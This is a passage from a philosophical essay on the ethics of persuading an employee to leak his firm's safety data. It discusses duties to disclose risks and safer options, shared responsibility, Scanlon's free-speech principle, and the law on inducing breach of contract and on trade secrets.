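The ten studies are about injuries, so they give him no evidence about what happens to employees who publish secrets, and he may have guessed badly. Suppose his expected loss of 6 units consists of 3 for lost pay, 2 for breaking his promise, and 1 for legal trouble, because he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a lawsuit, which would mean a loss of 10. The campaigner has worked with twenty such employees, and their firms sued ten of them. If the employee knew this and put his own chance of being sued at 50 per cent, the legal trouble would count for 5 and his total expected loss would be 10. At a credence of 0.56, publishing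 would then be worth about −1.1 to him instead of +2.9, and he would keep quiet.

So she can steer him as effectively by leaving out the lawsuits as by leaving out unfavourable studies. An honest account of the benefits is only half of the record he needs. She doesn't have to remind him of things he plainly knows, such as that he signed a contract. But she knows far more than he does about what happens to people who do what she is asking, and he will suffer the consequences if he guesses wrong. She therefore seems obliged to tell him, much as a surgeon should mention the risks of an operation to a patient who hasn't thought to ask.

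She should also tell him about any safer option she knows of. Suppose he could report the data in confidence to a safety regulator. This would prevent fewer injuries, so he values the benefit at 12, but he would lose only 3. If his credence is c, reporting is worth 12c − 3 to him and publishing is worth 16c − 6. At 0.56, reporting is worth about +3.7, more than publishing. He should prefer to publish only if his credence is above 0.75. If the campaigner talks as though his only choices were publishing and staying silent, she can lead him to take the larger risk without telling him anything false about either.

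A person may also agree without being convinced. In *Paternalistic persuasion*, Fleisje (2023) studied recordings of about 200 conversations between doctors and patients at a Norwegian hospital, and found ten in which the patient was reluctant to follow the doctor's suggestion. In one, a man due for a kidney stone operation wanted a general anaesthetic because he dreaded the needle for a spinal block and didn't want to be awake. The doctor asked about his fears, explained why the spinal block was better, and kept returning to it. The patient finally consented, with hesitation, but apparently still preferred the general anaesthetic.

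Fleisje says that this patient was "persuaded" but not "convinced", using "persuaded" more narrowly than Tsai does. A convinced patient has come to want the treatment, while one who is merely persuaded has only stopped resisting, perhaps to please the doctor. Fleisje admits that the line is blurred in practice and that a doctor can't always tell which she has achieved. The campaigner has the same difficulty, but she has a month in which to check. If she asks the engineer after two weeks whether he still wants to publish, and makes it easy for him to say no, she will learn more than she could from his agreement on the night.

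Mitchell and Douglas list harm to the person influenced among the things that can make influence wrong. They assume this without arguing for it, and the claim needs a limit. If any loss that followed from persuasion counted, it would be pro tanto wrong to persuade a willing and well-informed man to give his sister a kidney. The engineer's loss is more like the donor's if he understood it and accepted it for something he cared about. But his acceptance doesn't cancel what the campaigner owes him afterwards. She asked him to take the risk, so she has more reason than a bystander to help him find a lawyer or another job.

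### Does his decision clear her?

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré found throughout everyday speech and legal reasoning the idea that one person's free choice ends the responsibility of anyone who acted before him. If a man leaves a ladder in his garden and a burglar uses it, the burglar caused the theft. But they treated inducing somebody to act as a separate way of becoming responsible for what he does. Unlike the man with the ladder, who only provided a means, the campaigner gave the engineer his reason to publish.

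The campaigner also intended the engineer to publish his firm's data. She chose him and met him for that purpose. A researcher who publishes the same ten studies in a journal may foresee that an engineer somewhere will read them and release his firm's data. On the view that a person shares responsibility for an act she foresees and intends someone else to do, the campaigner shares responsibility for the engineer's act, and the researcher probably doesn't.

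That view becomes more convincing when things go well. If publication prevents forty injuries, the campaigner will surely think she deserves some of the credit, and most people would agree. She can hardly claim that credit and then say the engineer's dismissal was entirely his decision.

She and the engineer can share responsibility without each having half of it. Using the numbers assumed for Dahl's measure, there was a 2 per cent chance that the engineer would publish without her and a 60 per cent chance with her. Without his decision, there was no chance of publication. Each of them made most of the difference, so their contributions can't be parts of a single total, and any blame she deserves needn't reduce his. A threat to break his arm would have given him an excuse, and forged studies would largely have done so too. Honest evidence doesn't, because he knew what he was doing and why.

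They answer for somewhat different things, though. He has to justify breaking his promise, while she has to justify choosing him and asking him to take this risk on this evidence. A credence of 0.56 leaves a 44 per cent chance that publication does no good. If she persuades a hundred engineers with equally strong evidence, about forty-four of them will suffer the consequences of publishing without doing any good. None of them will have reasoned badly, and she won't have lied to anyone, but she could have predicted roughly how many would end up this way.

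### Scanlon's principle

The state might try to prevent such losses by forbidding people to persuade employees to disclose secrets. In *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave an influential argument against restrictions of this kind. He called his proposal the Millian Principle, after John Stuart Mill, and a class handout on MIT OpenCourseWare reproduces it. Under the principle, two sorts of harm can't help to justify a legal restriction on expression:

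- harm to people that consists in their coming to believe something false because of what someone expressed;
- harm from what people go on to do, if the expression contributed only by leading them to believe "these acts to be worth performing".

The engineer's disclosure belongs under the second. If it costs the firm a fortune, the state may still punish the engineer, but it can't ban the campaigner from showing him studies because of that loss. Scanlon reasoned that people who see themselves as autonomous can't let the state decide which reasons they may hear. He also thought that when someone weighs what he has heard and acts on it, his own judgement supersedes the speaker's contribution to the act.

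The principle covers only speech that leads the hearer to act by affecting his view of what is worth doing. Scanlon thought the law could stop an inventor from handing out a simple recipe for nerve gas, since the recipe gives people a means and not just a motive. Likewise, the campaigner would lose this protection if she taught the engineer how to copy the files without setting off an alarm.

The principle also doesn't make her morally blameless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech*, Scanlon's theory is a constraint on how the state may justify its laws, not a right that speakers hold. So it can be true both that the state may not stop her for this reason and that the engineer's family may rightly reproach her.

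Scanlon later came to think his principle was too strong. Taken literally, it would prevent a government from restricting misleading advertisements on the ground that customers believe them. In 1979 he turned to weighing the interests of speakers, audiences and bystanders, which can differ from one category of speech to another. In his *Comment on Shiffrin's thinker-based approach to freedom of speech*, he describes a constitutional right of free speech as a limit on government that people consider necessary to protect certain important values, and adds that even its supporters disagree about what those values are. Godfrey-Smith (2026) draws on the 1972 paper to argue for tolerance, but acknowledges that Scanlon has mostly disowned it.

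If we weigh interests in this way, the firm's loss can count, but it has to be weighed against the engineer's interest in learning what his silence does to other people, and the customers' interest in his learning it. A law against showing employees any evidence in favour of disclosure would sacrifice both of these interests. Many countries already have a law against pressing a particular person to break a particular contract, which sacrifices much less.

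### Inducing a breach of contract

The leading English case is *Lumley v Gye*, from 1853. The singer Johanna Wagner had agreed to perform only at Benjamin Lumley's theatre in London. Frederick Gye, who ran a rival theatre, got her to break the agreement by promising her more money. The court held that Lumley could sue Gye, even though Gye had no contract with him.

Gye used direct power, and Scanlon's principle would not protect him, because he did more than change Wagner's mind about the options she already had. The campaigner only showed the engineer what one of his options would do. Making her pay for the firm's losses would hold her liable for the kind of harm that Scanlon excluded in 1972.

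English judges may still hold a person liable for knowingly and intentionally persuading someone to break a contract, even if he did not lie, threaten anyone or act from spite. The defence of justification is narrow. In *Brimelow v Casson* (1924), a theatrical manager paid his chorus girls so little that some of them turned to prostitution. Representatives of the theatrical profession persuaded theatre owners to break their contracts with him, and the judge held that they were justified. The campaigner could argue that preventing injuries is at least as good a reason.

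American courts are more lenient toward people who only supply facts. Many follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, under which it isn't improper interference to give somebody truthful information, or honest advice that he has asked for. This rule would probably protect her for sharing the ten studies, but it might not protect her for saying "You should publish" if the engineer never asked for her opinion. The rule matches part of Tsai's worry because it treats uninvited advice more strictly than facts, although its purpose is to protect the firm's contract, not the engineer's independence.

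### The firm's secret

Whether the campaigner needs a justification depends partly on how strong a claim the firm has to its secret. Caulfield (2021), in *None of Your Business Ethics*, argues that secrecy is morally neutral in itself and that firms have a wide moral privilege to conceal information. One of his arguments concerns pay secrecy. Managers should avoid unfair pay, but if they can avoid it without disclosing what employees earn, they have no duty to disclose.

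The engineer's firm could say the same about injuries. If redesigning or recalling the product would protect customers as well as publishing the test data would, the firm may keep the data to itself. But a firm that knows about the injuries can use this defence only if it actually redesigns or recalls the product.

Caulfield also separates what a firm should do unprompted from what regulators should make firms do. Legislators might reasonably require every manufacturer to publish its safety tests so that outsiders can check them, even if no manufacturer had acted wrongly by keeping its tests private. So the campaigner could be right that the public would be better off with the data but wrong that the firm owed it to them.

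A privilege to keep a secret does not include a right to other people's help in keeping it. The firm may stay silent about its manufacturing costs, but a journalist may still work them out from public records. The firm has a special claim on the engineer because of his promise. The campaigner promised the firm nothing, so it can complain about her only for getting him to break his word, and that complaint is only as strong as his promise was.

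Promises of secrecy have limits. English judges have held since the 1850s that nobody can be bound to keep another's wrongdoing confidential. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects an employee who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected breach of the law. It doesn't give the same protection to an employee who posts the secret online.

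The customers have a strong claim to know about a danger they can't discover for themselves, but not to see the formulas and supplier prices that may be stored in the same files. The engineer presumably meant to protect that kind of information when he signed his contract, and he may never have meant to leave anyone in danger. If he releases only the failure rates, he breaks the wording of his promise but perhaps not much of its substance. If the campaigner urges him to release the whole archive because it would get more attention, she is asking him to wrong the firm further and run a greater risk of being sued, even though the extra material wouldn't protect anybody.
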